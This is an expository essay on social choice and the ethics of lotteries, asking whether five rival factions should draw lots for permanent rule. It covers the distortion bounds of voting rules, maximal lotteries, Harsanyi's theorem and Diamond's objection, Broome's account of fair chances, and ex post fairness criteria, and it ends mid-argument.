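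Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved that random dictatorship with n voters has a distortion of 3 − 2/n. The upper bound takes four steps:

1. Let o be the best alternative, and suppose the draw picks a voter whose distance from o is d. That voter's favourite, t, is no further from them than o is, so t and o are at most 2d apart.
2. Every other voter can reach t by way of o, so t costs each of them at most 2d more than o does. It costs the drawn voter no more than o does.
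3. The total cost of t is therefore at most the total cost of o plus 2(n − 1)d.
4. Across all n possible draws, the average of d is o's total cost divided by n. The expected total is therefore at most 1 + 2(n − 1)/n times o's total, which equals 3 − 2/n times.

Some elections reach this limit. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives one that closely resembles the compromise example. In it, z is at the centre of a star whose arms have length 1. Each arm has a voter at its midpoint and that voter's favourite at its tip. With five voters, z is 0.5 from every voter. Each favourite is 0.5 from one voter and 1.5 from the other four, an average of 1.3, so the ratio is 2.6. Any other lottery over the five favourites would give the same ratio.

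The draw can do just as badly when nearly all the voters agree. In Anshelevich and Postl's example, all the voters but one stand exactly at x, and the last stands midway between x and y and votes for y. With five voters, y wins only a fifth of the time, but the voters' total distance from y is nine times their total distance from x, so the expected total is again 2.6 times the best possible. The bound improves to 2 − 2/n if every voter stands exactly at their favourite, as when a committee chooses one of its own members, and would be 1.6 for the five factions.

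These figures are reassuring only if a common space represents the disagreement fairly. The five-faction example doesn't fit into one. If we measure each faction's loss as its shortfall from a utility of 1, its expected loss is 0.8 under the draw and 0.1 under z, a ratio of 8. In a common space, factions that are each 0.1 away from z can be at most 0.2 apart, yet each faction loses 1 when a rival rules. A common space therefore rules out compromises that give factions this far apart nearly everything they want. Such compromises may well exist when the factions care intensely about different things, and the draw can then waste far more than these bounds suggest.

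### What better rules achieve

No rule without chance has a distortion below 3. Suppose half the voters stand at x and the other half midway between x and y, leaning very slightly towards y, so the vote is tied. If the rule picks y, the cost is about three times that of x. If it picks x, the result is just as bad when half the voters instead stand at y and the rest lean slightly towards x from the middle, which would produce the same ballots. On these ballots, a coin toss between x and y has a distortion of 2, and no rule can do better.

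Rules that don't use chance can reach 3. One of them, Plurality Veto, gives each candidate a point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite of the candidates who still have points, and the last candidate with points wins.

Rules that use chance have improved quickly. The first to get below 3 by a fixed margin, published in 2024, reached 2.753, and two papers in 2026 lowered this to 2.5. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) then reached 2.1248. No rule can get below 2.1126, so there is little room left for improvement.

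These results assume honest ballots. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, distinguished the loss caused by requiring honesty from the loss caused by missing information. If voters truthfully reported their exact positions, the group could always pick the best alternative, for a ratio of 1. But in a plane, a strategy-proof rule that uses rankings can't guarantee a ratio below 7/3.

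The proof puts three alternatives at the corners of an equilateral triangle and starts with three voters whose rankings form a cycle. At least one alternative must have a chance of 1/3 or more. A voter who is equally far from the other two can honestly rank them in either order, so swapping them must not change that alternative's chance. After two such swaps, the ballots fit a situation in which two voters are at a different alternative and the third is midway between it and the first. The voters' total distance to the first alternative is now five times their total distance to the best one, but the first still has at least a 1/3 chance, so the expected ratio is at least 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/3. On a line, a strategy-proof rule that favours votes near the middle achieves a ratio of 2, and no rule based on rankings can do better, even with honest voters.

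| Rule | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Random dictatorship with n voters | 3 − 2/n |
| Best rule without chance | 3 |
| Limit for strategy-proof rules using rankings, in a plane | 7/3, about 2.33 |
| Best known rule with chance | 2.1248 |
| Limit for any rule using rankings | 2.1126 |

Seddighin and Seddighin note that the rules with the lowest ratios may spread probability over many candidates, including some whom most voters find unacceptable, and that such lotteries are hard to explain and audit. They proved that a lottery over two well-chosen candidates can always achieve a ratio below 3, though the improvement they could guarantee is tiny. No rule that draws from only two candidates can guarantee a ratio below 7/3.

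### Maximal lotteries

The main rival to random dictatorship is the *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965. It is defined by a game in which two players each name an alternative, and the winner is the player whose alternative a randomly chosen voter prefers. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing an alternative at random that wins this game at least half the time, whatever the opponent names.

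The calculation needs only the result of each majority vote between two alternatives. Suppose nine voters have these rankings:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, a, b |

Here a beats b by 6 votes to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. In such a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margin is 5 between b and c, 1 between c and a, and 3 between a and b, so a gets 5/9, b gets 1/9 and c gets 3/9. These probabilities balance against b because a beats b by 3, c loses to b by 5, and 5/9 × 3 equals 3/9 × 5. Drawing a ballot would instead give a, b and c probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. With more alternatives, a computer can find the balancing probabilities by linear programming.

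If one alternative beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. For the five factions, z beats each faction's own rule by four votes to one, so everyone gets 0.9 instead of 0.2. But z would win by the same margin if it were worth only 0.1 to each faction, and then they would all prefer drawing from the hat. In the two-voter example, every contest is a tie, so every lottery is maximal and the method gives no guidance.

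Maximal lotteries also resist clones, which are near-copies of an alternative that every voter ranks next to the original. Adding clones can divide an alternative's probability among the copies, but it doesn't change the other alternatives' chances. Drawing a ballot also has this property, but drawing a name from a hat doesn't, since one of five factions could raise its chance from 1/5 to 1/3 by entering under two names.

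In the worst case, a maximal lottery has a distortion of 3, the same as random dictatorship. Cai and colleagues connect the two with a family of rules. Each rule changes the game so that one player draws k alternatives and the opponent draws one. With k = 1 the result is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship. At k = 2 the distortion is 7/3, which is lower than that of either a maximal lottery or random dictatorship.

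Maximal lotteries give up strategy-proofness. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, one voter ranks a over c over b, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. Majorities prefer c to both a and b, so c wins for certain. If the first voter moves c to the bottom of their ballot, the majorities form a cycle and each alternative gets probability 1/3. Suppose that voter gives a utility 1, b utility 0 and c utility u. The lie changes their expected utility from u to (1 + u)/3, which is a gain only when u is below 1/2. The voter therefore has reason to lie only if they find the compromise poor, and doing so deprives the others of a certain win for c.

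### Whether honesty is worth the price

Defenders of the draw can reply that honesty matters more than efficiency when the stakes are very high. Brandt and colleagues give two general reasons for wanting honest voting. First, if people can manipulate a rule, they can gain by finding out how others will vote and working out which lies would help them, and some have more resources for this than others. Second, manipulation puts the rule's other merits in doubt, because the proofs assume honest ballots. With permanent control at stake, each faction would probably spend heavily on looking for a useful lie.

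This is a good argument against relying on maximal lotteries, but a weaker one for the hat. High stakes also make it worse to pass over a compromise. And the draw reveals only the factions' honest first choices, but they need to find out how much each of them would value z. They might learn this by bargaining, with the draw as the fallback.

They could also keep honest ballots and still give the compromise a chance. Brandt and colleagues proved that a strategy-proof scheme with *m* alternatives can guarantee at most a 2/*m* chance to an alternative that beats all others by majority. The pair vote, which draws two alternatives and holds a majority vote between them, reaches this limit. With z and the five factions on the list, z would win with probability 1/3. If the factions' rankings of one another are evenly spread, each faction would rule with probability 2/15, so its expected utility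 would be 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/15, or about 0.43, more than twice what it is under the hat. But the pair vote isn't ex post efficient on every list. With six alternatives and at least five voters, any strategy-proof scheme that guarantees a majority winner a 1/3 chance must sometimes give a dominated alternative a chance of at least 4/15.

Honest ballots matter less if the group can check what people want. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) gives a method that checks only a few reports. Everyone reports their utilities, and each alternative gets a probability proportional to some power of its total. In the example, z has a total of 4.5 and each faction's rule has a total of 1, so if the power is 2, z wins with probability 20.25/25.25, or about 80%. The square of a total is a sum of products of two people's reports, so the method can draw one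 of these products and check only the people in it. If anyone checked has lied, the group discards their report and starts again.

Higher powers bring the result closer to the best total but require more checks. With *m* alternatives, checking about ln(*m*)/ε people secures at least 1 − ε of the best possible total and leaves people little to gain from lying. For six alternatives and ε = 0.1, that is about 18 people, whether the electorate has a thousand members or a billion. Without any checks, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than 1/*m* of the best total.

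With only five factions, the number of checks is hardly a problem, but verifying how strongly each faction prefers one outcome to another is. Fotakis and colleagues' method works when a preference rests on a fact that outsiders can confirm. Their example is a home address, which determines how far someone lives from a planned facility. They also cite earlier work showing that checks are almost useless if small lies can get past them. No document can prove how much a faction would value a century under a shared council. Outsiders could roughly estimate this from which rivals it has worked with, or what it has given up to avoid their rule, but a faction that knew others were watching could change its behaviour.

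## Testing fairness before the draw: what an equal chance is worth

Drawing from the hat can deprive the five factions of a compromise that all of them would prefer. Defenders of the draw usually answer that it is fair because every faction has the same chance before the draw. To see what the equal chance is worth by itself, suppose that no compromise is available and that the evaluator thinks any of the five would rule equally well. The evaluator could hand control to A. One faction would then have 100 and the other four 10 each, which is also what the draw produces. If the draw is better, it must be because B, C, D and E had a chance to rule, even if none of them won.

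### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that leaves no room for such a chance to matter. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its premises:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
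- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This condition is *ex ante Pareto*.

The overall value of a lottery is therefore a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities. If the evaluator is also impartial, so that it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being, the weights are equal once everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

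Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Under one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same 1/2 chance under both lotteries, so by ex ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. By expected utility theory, the value of each lottery is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If two coconuts count as zero, then

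value(both get their fruit) = value(only Ann does) + value(only Bob does).

Ann and Bob now compete for a single prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to Ann yields a total of 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin yields 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the two are equally good by this measure. For the five factions, handing control to A gives a total of 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Drawing from the hat gives 5 × 28 = 140, and a draw that picks A 96% of the time also gives 140. Making the chances equal therefore adds nothing to the total.

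The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory offered one. The dispute affects how an evaluator should compare unequal results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is higher when two people have five units of well-being each than when one has ten and the other has none. But this doesn't support the case for the draw, because nobody in the example gets half a prize, and half a chance of the prize has half its utility however utility relates to well-being.

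A more serious limit is that Harsanyi's work concerns risk, where the probabilities are given (Mongin and Pivato 2018). The odds of the draw are known, but nobody knows the odds that B would govern cruelly. Two factions may both favour a lottery only because they hold conflicting beliefs about what each ruler would do. Greaves cites an argument that people are sovereign in matters of taste but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. If that argument is right, every faction's support for a lottery is weaker evidence that the lottery is good.

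### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Diamond (1967) rejected Harsanyi's conclusion. He thought tossing a coin was better than simply giving Ann the prize, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance too.

Diamond accepted that individuals may follow expected utility theory, but denied that the overall ranking must do so. He rejected the axiom of *independence*, which implies that replacing one result in a lottery with an equally good result leaves the lottery's value unchanged. Suppose it is equally good whether Ann or Bob gets a prize, and a coin toss gives it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. By independence, replacing "Bob gets it" with "Ann gets it" doesn't change the toss's value. After the replacement, Ann wins either way, so the original toss and a certain win for Ann must be equally good. Diamond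 objected that this substitution removes Bob's chance of winning, which is what made the toss fair.

An evaluator who agrees with him could apply a dislike of inequality to people's expected utilities, for example by adding up their square roots instead of the utilities themselves. Handing control to A then scores √100 + 4 × √10, or about 22.6, while the hat scores 5 × √28, or about 26.5.

The philosopher John Broome suggested keeping both the toss and the axiom by describing the results more fully. "Ann gets the prize after a fair toss" is then a different result from "Ann gets the prize because somebody gave it to her", and it can have a higher value. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, notes that if a description may include the history behind a result, the axiom no longer excludes much. The evaluator also still has to explain what the fair toss adds.

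Fleurbaey himself thinks that an equal chance adds less than Diamond supposed. His argument starts with a selection device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann, using the device is the same as giving her the prize, and an impartial evaluator would think it just as good if the name were Bob. If nobody can read the name, the evaluator's judgement shouldn't change, because it was the same for either name. A coin is very much like this device, since the conditions in which it is tossed determine how it lands. A truly random device makes no practical difference, because the evaluator still knows that one person will win and the other will lose, so that before the draw the eventual loser has false hopes and the eventual winner has false fears.

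Fleurbaey allows that tossing a coin is better than giving Ann the prize because she is the niece of the king's butler. But he finds it plausible that if an earlier toss had picked Ann, giving her the prize would be as good as tossing a coin now. On this view, what matters is that an impartial process picked the winner, not the chance itself.

### Keeping bad reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone explains the value of lotteries in a similar way. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2022) describes his view that a lottery has a "sanitizing" effect. Nobody can predict or steer a properly run draw, so favouritism and bribery can't influence who wins. The odds needn't be equal, so even a biased coin will do, provided nobody knows which side it favours when they decide what heads and tails will mean.

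The best argument for drawing lots from a hat is probably that the five factions have no neutral judge. Each would choose itself, and the others would have good reason to distrust any argument it made about the candidates' merits, because that argument would also be a bid for power.

But a lottery keeps out good reasons along with bad ones. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, associates lotteries with uncertainty, indifference, indeterminacy and incommensurability, where people have no reason to choose one candidate over another. The factions, however, have plenty of reasons and disagree about how much each one counts. If D has a record of massacring its opponents, that is an excellent reason not to let D rule, but the draw takes no account of it. Stone's account supports a draw only among candidates who remain after good reasons have been used to rule out the others, or in a group where nobody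 can be trusted to apply those reasons.

Elster also describes the opposite mistake. People are reluctant to admit that reason can no longer settle a question, and they prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason". A long inquiry into which faction has the best values could easily become such a ritual, especially if everyone conducting it belongs to a faction.

The lottery also doesn't remove bias from the decision to hold one. Spiekermann gives the case of an official who may either give a good to Y or toss a coin between Y and Z. The official may choose the toss out of partiality to Z, who would otherwise get nothing, even though the toss looks impartial. Similarly, the weakest of the five factions has the most to gain from proposing a lottery.

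The draw itself may also be open to influence. Elster recalls how Darius and his competitors agreed that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a set place on a set day. Darius arranged for his horse to be with a mare there beforehand, so that it could be expected to neigh.

An honest draw prevents partiality only in choosing the winner, who is then free to favour their own side for as long as they rule. This hardly matters when a lottery allocates a kidney, because the recipient gains no power over the other patients.

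### Giving everyone a share of the chance

In Broome's theory, a person has a *claim* to a good when a reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them, as when an ill person has a claim to see a doctor. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor can't save one of them and still treat them equally. But the doctor can give each an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of their claims.

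Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that a lottery is only second best on this theory. Broome's fairness concerns only how people do relative to one another, so giving the kidney to neither patient would be perfectly fair. But that would waste the kidney, and the benefit of saving a life outweighs the unfairness of giving it to only one patient. The doctor should therefore use the kidney, and draw lots because that is less unfair than simply choosing.

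When the benefit is smaller or the rivalry is fiercer, it may be right to withhold the good. In one of Piller's examples, two competing states would both rather see a prestigious project go to neither of them than accept a coin toss for it.

Control of the future may be closer to that project than to the kidney, because the office of permanent ruler can stay empty without anyone having to die. If a continued stand-off without a ruler were worth 40 to each faction, compared with 28 for the draw, fairness and the interests of all five would both favour leaving the office empty. The kidney argument applies only if going without a ruler would be disastrous, for instance because the factions would fight.

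When claims are unequal, Broome would give people with stronger claims a better chance, while Stone and some others think a lottery is appropriate only to break ties between exactly equal claims. According to Elster, Georgia's weighted land lottery of 1832 gave each citizen one chance, but gave orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families two. If half of all people belong to faction A, giving each faction one slip gives the factions equal chances, but not the people in them.

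### Claims to rule and claims not to be ruled badly

Broome doesn't settle what people have claims to, and Piller shows that this can determine whether their claims are equal. If ill people have a claim to medical treatment, the young and the old have equal claims, but if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger one. Anyone who uses Broome's theory must settle what people have claims to before drawing lots.

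It is hard to see why anyone would owe A the power to rule the other four. A patient's claim to a kidney rests on need, and nobody needs to govern other people forever. Each faction wants to rule, but wanting a good does not create a claim to it. If no faction has a claim to rule, their claims are equal only in that all are zero, and an equal chance of ruling has no claim to satisfy.

A claim not to be ruled badly is much more plausible, and everybody has it, but one ruler can satisfy it for all five factions at once. Suppose A would govern everyone decently and D would govern only for D's benefit. Choosing A satisfies all five claims, while drawing between A and D puts four of them at risk. Broome accepts a requirement, separate from fairness, that claims should be satisfied, and here it favours A. A lottery helps with this kind of claim only if the evaluator can't tell which factions would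 govern decently, or if all of them would govern equally well.

People might instead have equal claims to a share in controlling their common future. These claims do conflict, because more control for A leaves less for the others. But control may be a good that can be divided.

Spiekermann lists widely accepted conditions for using a lottery. The good must be scarce, and either impossible to divide or so damaged by division that nobody should divide it. Fairness must also matter more in that case than the reasons for using other methods. Sole control is scarce and indivisible by definition, since only one faction can have it. Control in general is neither, because the factions could divide it by territory or subject, take turns, or govern through a council in which each has a veto over certain decisions.

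Each of these arrangements might fail. Borders could lead to wars, vetoes could block urgent action, and the faction with the first turn might refuse to leave. But supporters of choosing a ruler by lot have to show that all of them would fail badly, because a government, unlike a kidney, can be shared. If the factions disagree only about the order of turns, they can draw lots for that.

### Whether a chance is a benefit

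In *From Choice to Chance?*, the philosopher Henning doubts that anyone has a duty to hold a lottery between people with equal claims. He accepts that a lottery can be a practical way to decide and can relieve people of a hard choice. But he denies that a chance of a good can partly satisfy a claim to it.

He compares chances with can openers. Several hungry people want a single can of food. Under one procedure, everyone first gets a can opener, and then one person gets the can. Under another, one person gets the can and an opener together. In the first procedure, each person is better off having an opener, in case they get the can. But the losers' openers do not partly satisfy their claim to food. Chances may likewise be useful only as a step towards the good within one kind of procedure.

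Henning also argues that treating a chance as a benefit counts the same thing twice. To a faction, a probability p of ruling has an expected utility of 10 + 90p. Suppose B can choose between the hat, which gives it a 20% chance, and a sealed envelope that already contains the winner's name. B has some reason to think the name is its own and puts the probability at 21%. The hat is worth 28 to B and the envelope 28.9. If a fair chance were a further benefit worth 2, the hat would be worth 30 and B should choose it, even though by its own estimate this makes it less likely to rule. But a faction that cares only about ruling has no reason to choose the hat.

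After the draw, the chance seems to matter even less. Suppose a patient has lost a fair toss and the authorities offer a new one with worse odds. The patient would be foolish to refuse just to preserve the value of having once had a 50% chance. A faction facing centuries under a hostile ruler would surely care as little about its lost 20% chance.

These examples are convincing evidence against the idea that a chance makes the loser better off. They weaken Diamond's argument less, since an evaluator can care about how chances are spread without thinking that each chance is a possession. They do not affect Stone's argument, which requires only that bad reasons had no influence.

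Spiekermann argues that the chance of winning also gives the loser a reason to accept the result. Ideally, someone can truthfully tell the loser, "you could easily have won". A fresh coin toss makes this true, because a tiny change in the toss would have reversed the result. He contrasts this with a lottery that reuses the numbers by which Dutch universities once assigned students to cities. To win, a loser aged 50 would have needed a different number when applying to university, and so might have studied in another city, made other friends and become quite a different person. Hearing that such a person would have won is little comfort to the loser.

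Even among fresh draws with equal odds, people may prefer one method to another. Letsou, Naeh and Segal, in *All probabilities are equal, but some probabilities are more equal than others*, analyse people who judge a lottery one stage at a time. Under their assumptions, when a group must pick one winner, everyone likes having an impartial person draw a name at least as much as taking turns to pull slips from an urn. People near the end of the queue, but not last, like taking turns least; in a group of five, this is the fourth person.

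Drawing from the hat passes Spiekermann's test for people alive at the time of the draw, but not for those who come later. He notes that a person conceived at a different time would almost certainly have different genes and so, he assumes, would be a different person. If B had won instead of A, nearly everybody's life would have gone differently, and after a while different children would exist. It would be false to tell someone living under A's rule two centuries later that they could easily have been on the winning side. If the ruler is permanent, almost everyone the draw affects may be among these later people.

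### The demand for another toss

If equal chances are valuable in the way Diamond thought, it is not obvious why one toss should be enough. The objection runs as follows:

1. Before the toss, the evaluator prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the prize, because the toss gives Bob a chance.
2. The coin lands in Ann's favour, but she doesn't have the prize yet.
3. The evaluator can now give Ann the prize or toss again. As far as the future is concerned, this is the same choice as before.
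4. If tossing was better then, it is better now, so the evaluator should toss again.
5. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the prize.

The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a defence of expected utility for the evaluator. He required *dynamic consistency*, which means that a plan chosen at the start must still be best when the time comes to carry it out. He also required decisions to depend only on what can still happen. Diamond's evaluator can't meet both requirements. The plan "toss once and give the prize to the winner" looks best at first, but after the toss an evaluator who looks only forward prefers to toss again. The conflict disappears if, as Harsanyi concluded, the toss was never better than giving Ann the prize.

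In 1989, the economist Mark Machina replied with a story about a mother who has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she prefers to toss a coin. The boy loses, reminds her that she said a toss was better than giving the treat to his sister, and demands another toss. She answers that he has had his chance. Her preference is consistent, because she wanted each child to have one fair chance and both have had it. The boy's argument works only if she must ignore the toss that already happened.

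Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal (1992) made a similar reply. According to Fleurbaey, they kept dynamic consistency and dropped Hammond's requirement that only the future counts. An evaluator can then plan to toss once and stick to the plan, because the need for a toss depends on whether one has already happened.

This seems a minor drawback. People often decide what they should do now by considering the past, as when they keep a promise or pay a debt. But the evaluator then has to decide which past chances count. A might argue that the long struggle for power already gave everyone a chance, so no draw is necessary. The others could reply that their chances in the struggle were never equal, and that wealth and force influenced it in the way a lottery is meant to prevent.

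So a loser who demands a new draw merely because it lost has a weak case. Henning points out that a draw gives someone a 20% chance of a good only if people treat the result as binding, and even a defender of lotteries can use this point. If B could get a new draw by asking for one, the first draw would not have given any of the five a 20% chance of lasting control. (Whether B must also obey the winner is a separate matter.) B has a much better case if somebody rigged the draw, because then B never had its 20% chance.

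New claimants are harder to deal with. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses a case by the philosopher Gerard Vong in which two sailors fall overboard and the ship has one buoy. The captain draws lots and sailor B wins, but two more sailors fall in before the captain can throw the buoy. Vong argues that Broome's theory would exclude the first loser and give B and the newcomers equal chances in another draw. Each newcomer would then have a 1/3 chance overall, and each of the first two sailors 1/6, only because the newcomers fell in later.

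Vong would cancel the first result and include all four sailors in a new draw. Broome objects that this ignores B's win, and B might win draw after draw and drown after losing the last one. He suggests excluding the first loser and giving B a 1/2 chance in the new draw and each newcomer a 1/4 chance. Everyone's overall chance is then 1/4. Le Blevennec defends this solution.

Suppose the hat has picked A, and a sixth faction, F, becomes powerful enough to demand a place before A takes control. The same three methods give these results:

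| Method | Chances in the new draw | Overall chances |
|---|---|---|
| A and F draw with equal odds | A 1/2, F 1/2 | A to E 1/10 each, F 1/2 |
| All six draw again | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| A and F draw, with extra weight for A | A 5/6, F 1/6 | 1/6 each |

The weighted draw respects A's win and still gives F an equal chance. It gives B, C, D and E no second chance, so they gain nothing by encouraging a newcomer to come forward. The captain can settle the matter by throwing the buoy, but a ruler with permanent control may govern for centuries and will go on affecting people who were not in the draw, so there is no obvious date after which a new group comes too late to have a claim.

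## Testing fairness after the draw: who ends up with what

Drawing a name from a hat gives each of the five factions an equal chance to rule, but the winner then rules the other four, perhaps for centuries. An evaluator may care less about the chances than about how people will live once they know the result.

In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato compare theories of fairness using four *prospects* for two people. A prospect lists what each person gets for each result of a coin toss. A utility of 1 means getting everything one wants, and 0 means getting nothing.

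| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A. Outright rule | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| B. Draw for the office | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| C. Shared gamble | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| D. Power-sharing | Ann 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Ann 0.5, Bob 0.5 |

Outright rule is an ordinary dictatorship, in which Ann governs however the coin lands. In the draw for the office, a name pulled from a hat decides which of the two people rules. The shared gamble is a bet on a ruler's values, in which both people live well if the ruler governs well and both suffer if not. Under power-sharing, each person is certain to get half of what they want. The expected total is 1 in every case, so any difference in ranking comes from how a theory treats inequality and risk. The value of exactly 0.5 for power-sharing is a convenience, since a real council might give people much more or much less than half of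 what they want.

### Ranking the four prospects

A utilitarian evaluator, who adds up expected utilities, is indifferent between all four.

An evaluator who wants equal chances, as Diamond did, looks at each person's expected utility. Under outright rule, expected utility is 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, and under each of the other prospects it is 0.5 for both. Adding the square roots of the two expected utilities gives 1 for outright rule and about 1.41 for each of the others. By this measure the draw and power-sharing are equally good, although the draw always leaves somebody with nothing.

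The obvious way to score results instead is to add up the square roots of what people actually get, then average over heads and tails. Outright rule and the draw both score 1, and power-sharing scores 1.41. The shared gamble also scores 1, the average of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. This is odd, because the gamble never makes one person better off than the other, and both are indifferent between it and power-sharing. Fleurbaey objects that this method imposes more caution than people want, even when there is no inequality to justify it.

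His own criterion separates inequality from risk. For each result of the toss, the evaluator finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the level of utility that would be just as good overall if everyone had it. With square roots and *n* people, the formula is

e = ((√u₁ + … + √uₙ) / n)².

If one person has 1 and the other has 0, the average of the square roots is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. So this evaluator thinks that giving one person everything is only as good as giving both people 0.25. The evaluator then averages the equivalents over heads and tails. Outright rule and the draw score 0.25, because each produces one winner and one loser however the coin lands. The shared gamble scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and power-sharing also scores 0.5. (Mongin and Pivato report that this criterion puts power-sharing above the shared gamble, but the formula ties them.)

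Other transformations can replace the square root. An evaluator with no aversion to inequality is a utilitarian and uses the plain average. One who cares only about the worst-off person uses the lowest utility, which gives both outright rule and the draw a score of 0.

Many people would place the draw somewhere between outright rule and power-sharing, which neither ex ante equality nor Fleurbaey's criterion does. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, offers a formula that can. He begins with two brothers who are both football fans and have one ticket to the Super Bowl. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances, but the loser will still envy the winner. Saito values a lottery at

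δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected U(payoffs),

where U measures how good a distribution is and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. His main version of U describes someone who takes part, and who dislikes having less than other people and also dislikes having more. The formula works with other measures too. One that suits an impartial evaluator is the average utility minus a quarter of the gap between the two people.

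When δ is ½, outright rule scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, because its expected and actual payoffs are the same, 1 and 0. The draw scores 0.375, which is the average of 0.5 for its equal expected payoffs and 0.25 for its actual payoffs, whichever way the coin lands. The shared gamble and power-sharing each score 0.5.

| Criterion | A. Outright rule | B. Draw | C. Shared gamble | D. Power-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
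| Expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equality of chances (square roots) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion (square roots) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saito's mixture (equal weights) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mongin and Pivato describe another compromise, by Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, that can give the same order as Saito's. The evaluator averages each prospect's four entries using several sets of weights, and keeps the lowest average. With the weights in their example, outright rule scores 0.3, the draw 0.4, and the other two 0.5.

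Saito's mixture matches a common intuition, but it can favour a draw that leaves the loser with less than they would get under outright rule. Suppose Ann could rule for certain while leaving Bob with 0.1 instead of nothing. This scores 0.55 − 0.225 = 0.325, so an evaluator using the mixture would still choose the draw, which scores 0.375. The loser would then end up with 0 instead of 0.1, and the winner would get no more than Ann would have had. The evaluator would prefer outright rule only if Bob got more than 1/6, which is a lot for the loser to give up for a coin toss when the result lasts for life.

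The same mixture also ranks a council worth 0.45 to each person above the draw, although both people would prefer the draw. Fleurbaey objects that mixtures add up the drawbacks of the two approaches they combine.

### How much the losers lose

For each of the five factions, ruling is worth 100 and being ruled is worth 10, so the hat is worth 28 to each before the draw. After the draw, the average of the square roots is (10 + 4 × 3.16)/5, or about 4.53, and its square is about 20.5. Under Fleurbaey's criterion, the hat is therefore only as good as guaranteeing each faction 20.5. A council worth 25 to each faction would be better by this criterion, even though all five would rather draw.

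This penalty depends heavily on how well the losers live. If being ruled by a rival were worth 64, the lottery would be worth 71.2 to each faction before the draw and would score about 70.6 after it. The penalty is small because the losers still do well. An evaluator who cares about results therefore gains more from limiting what the winner may do than from making the odds exactly equal.

A policy that gives people equal chances can also leave them with less equal results. Mongin and Pivato take an example from *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico 2006), a law review article that asks whether policymakers should care about "the equality of prospects or the prospects for equality". Under one policy, the first person always gets 3 and the second always gets 1. Under another, a coin toss gives one of them 4 and the other 0. An evaluator who looks at chances prefers the toss, because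 each person can expect 2 on average. But the fixed division always leaves a smaller gap between them, and Fleurbaey's criterion, calculated with square roots, ranks it higher, at about 1.87 compared with 1 for the toss.

The factions could easily face this choice. Suppose the only workable settlement makes A the senior partner for good and the others junior partners. B could fairly complain that it never had a chance at the senior position. But if the alternative is a draw that would leave four factions with nothing, giving B an equal chance would make life much worse for most of the factions.

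### Three principles that conflict

The theories disagree because three attractive principles can't all be true if the evaluator is impartial between Ann and Bob:

- Ex ante Pareto, which Harsanyi also assumed: the evaluator shares any preference or indifference that everyone has.
- Inequality aversion: a certain equal division is better than a certain unequal one with the same total.
- *Dominance*: if the results of two prospects are equally good however the coin lands, the prospects are equally good. If one has the better result however the coin lands, it is better.

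Fleurbaey gives a short proof, which works with the prospects in the table:

1. Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the draw and 0.5 from power-sharing. By ex ante Pareto, the draw is as good as power-sharing.
2. By inequality aversion, power-sharing is better than outright rule by Ann.
3. The draw is therefore better than outright rule.
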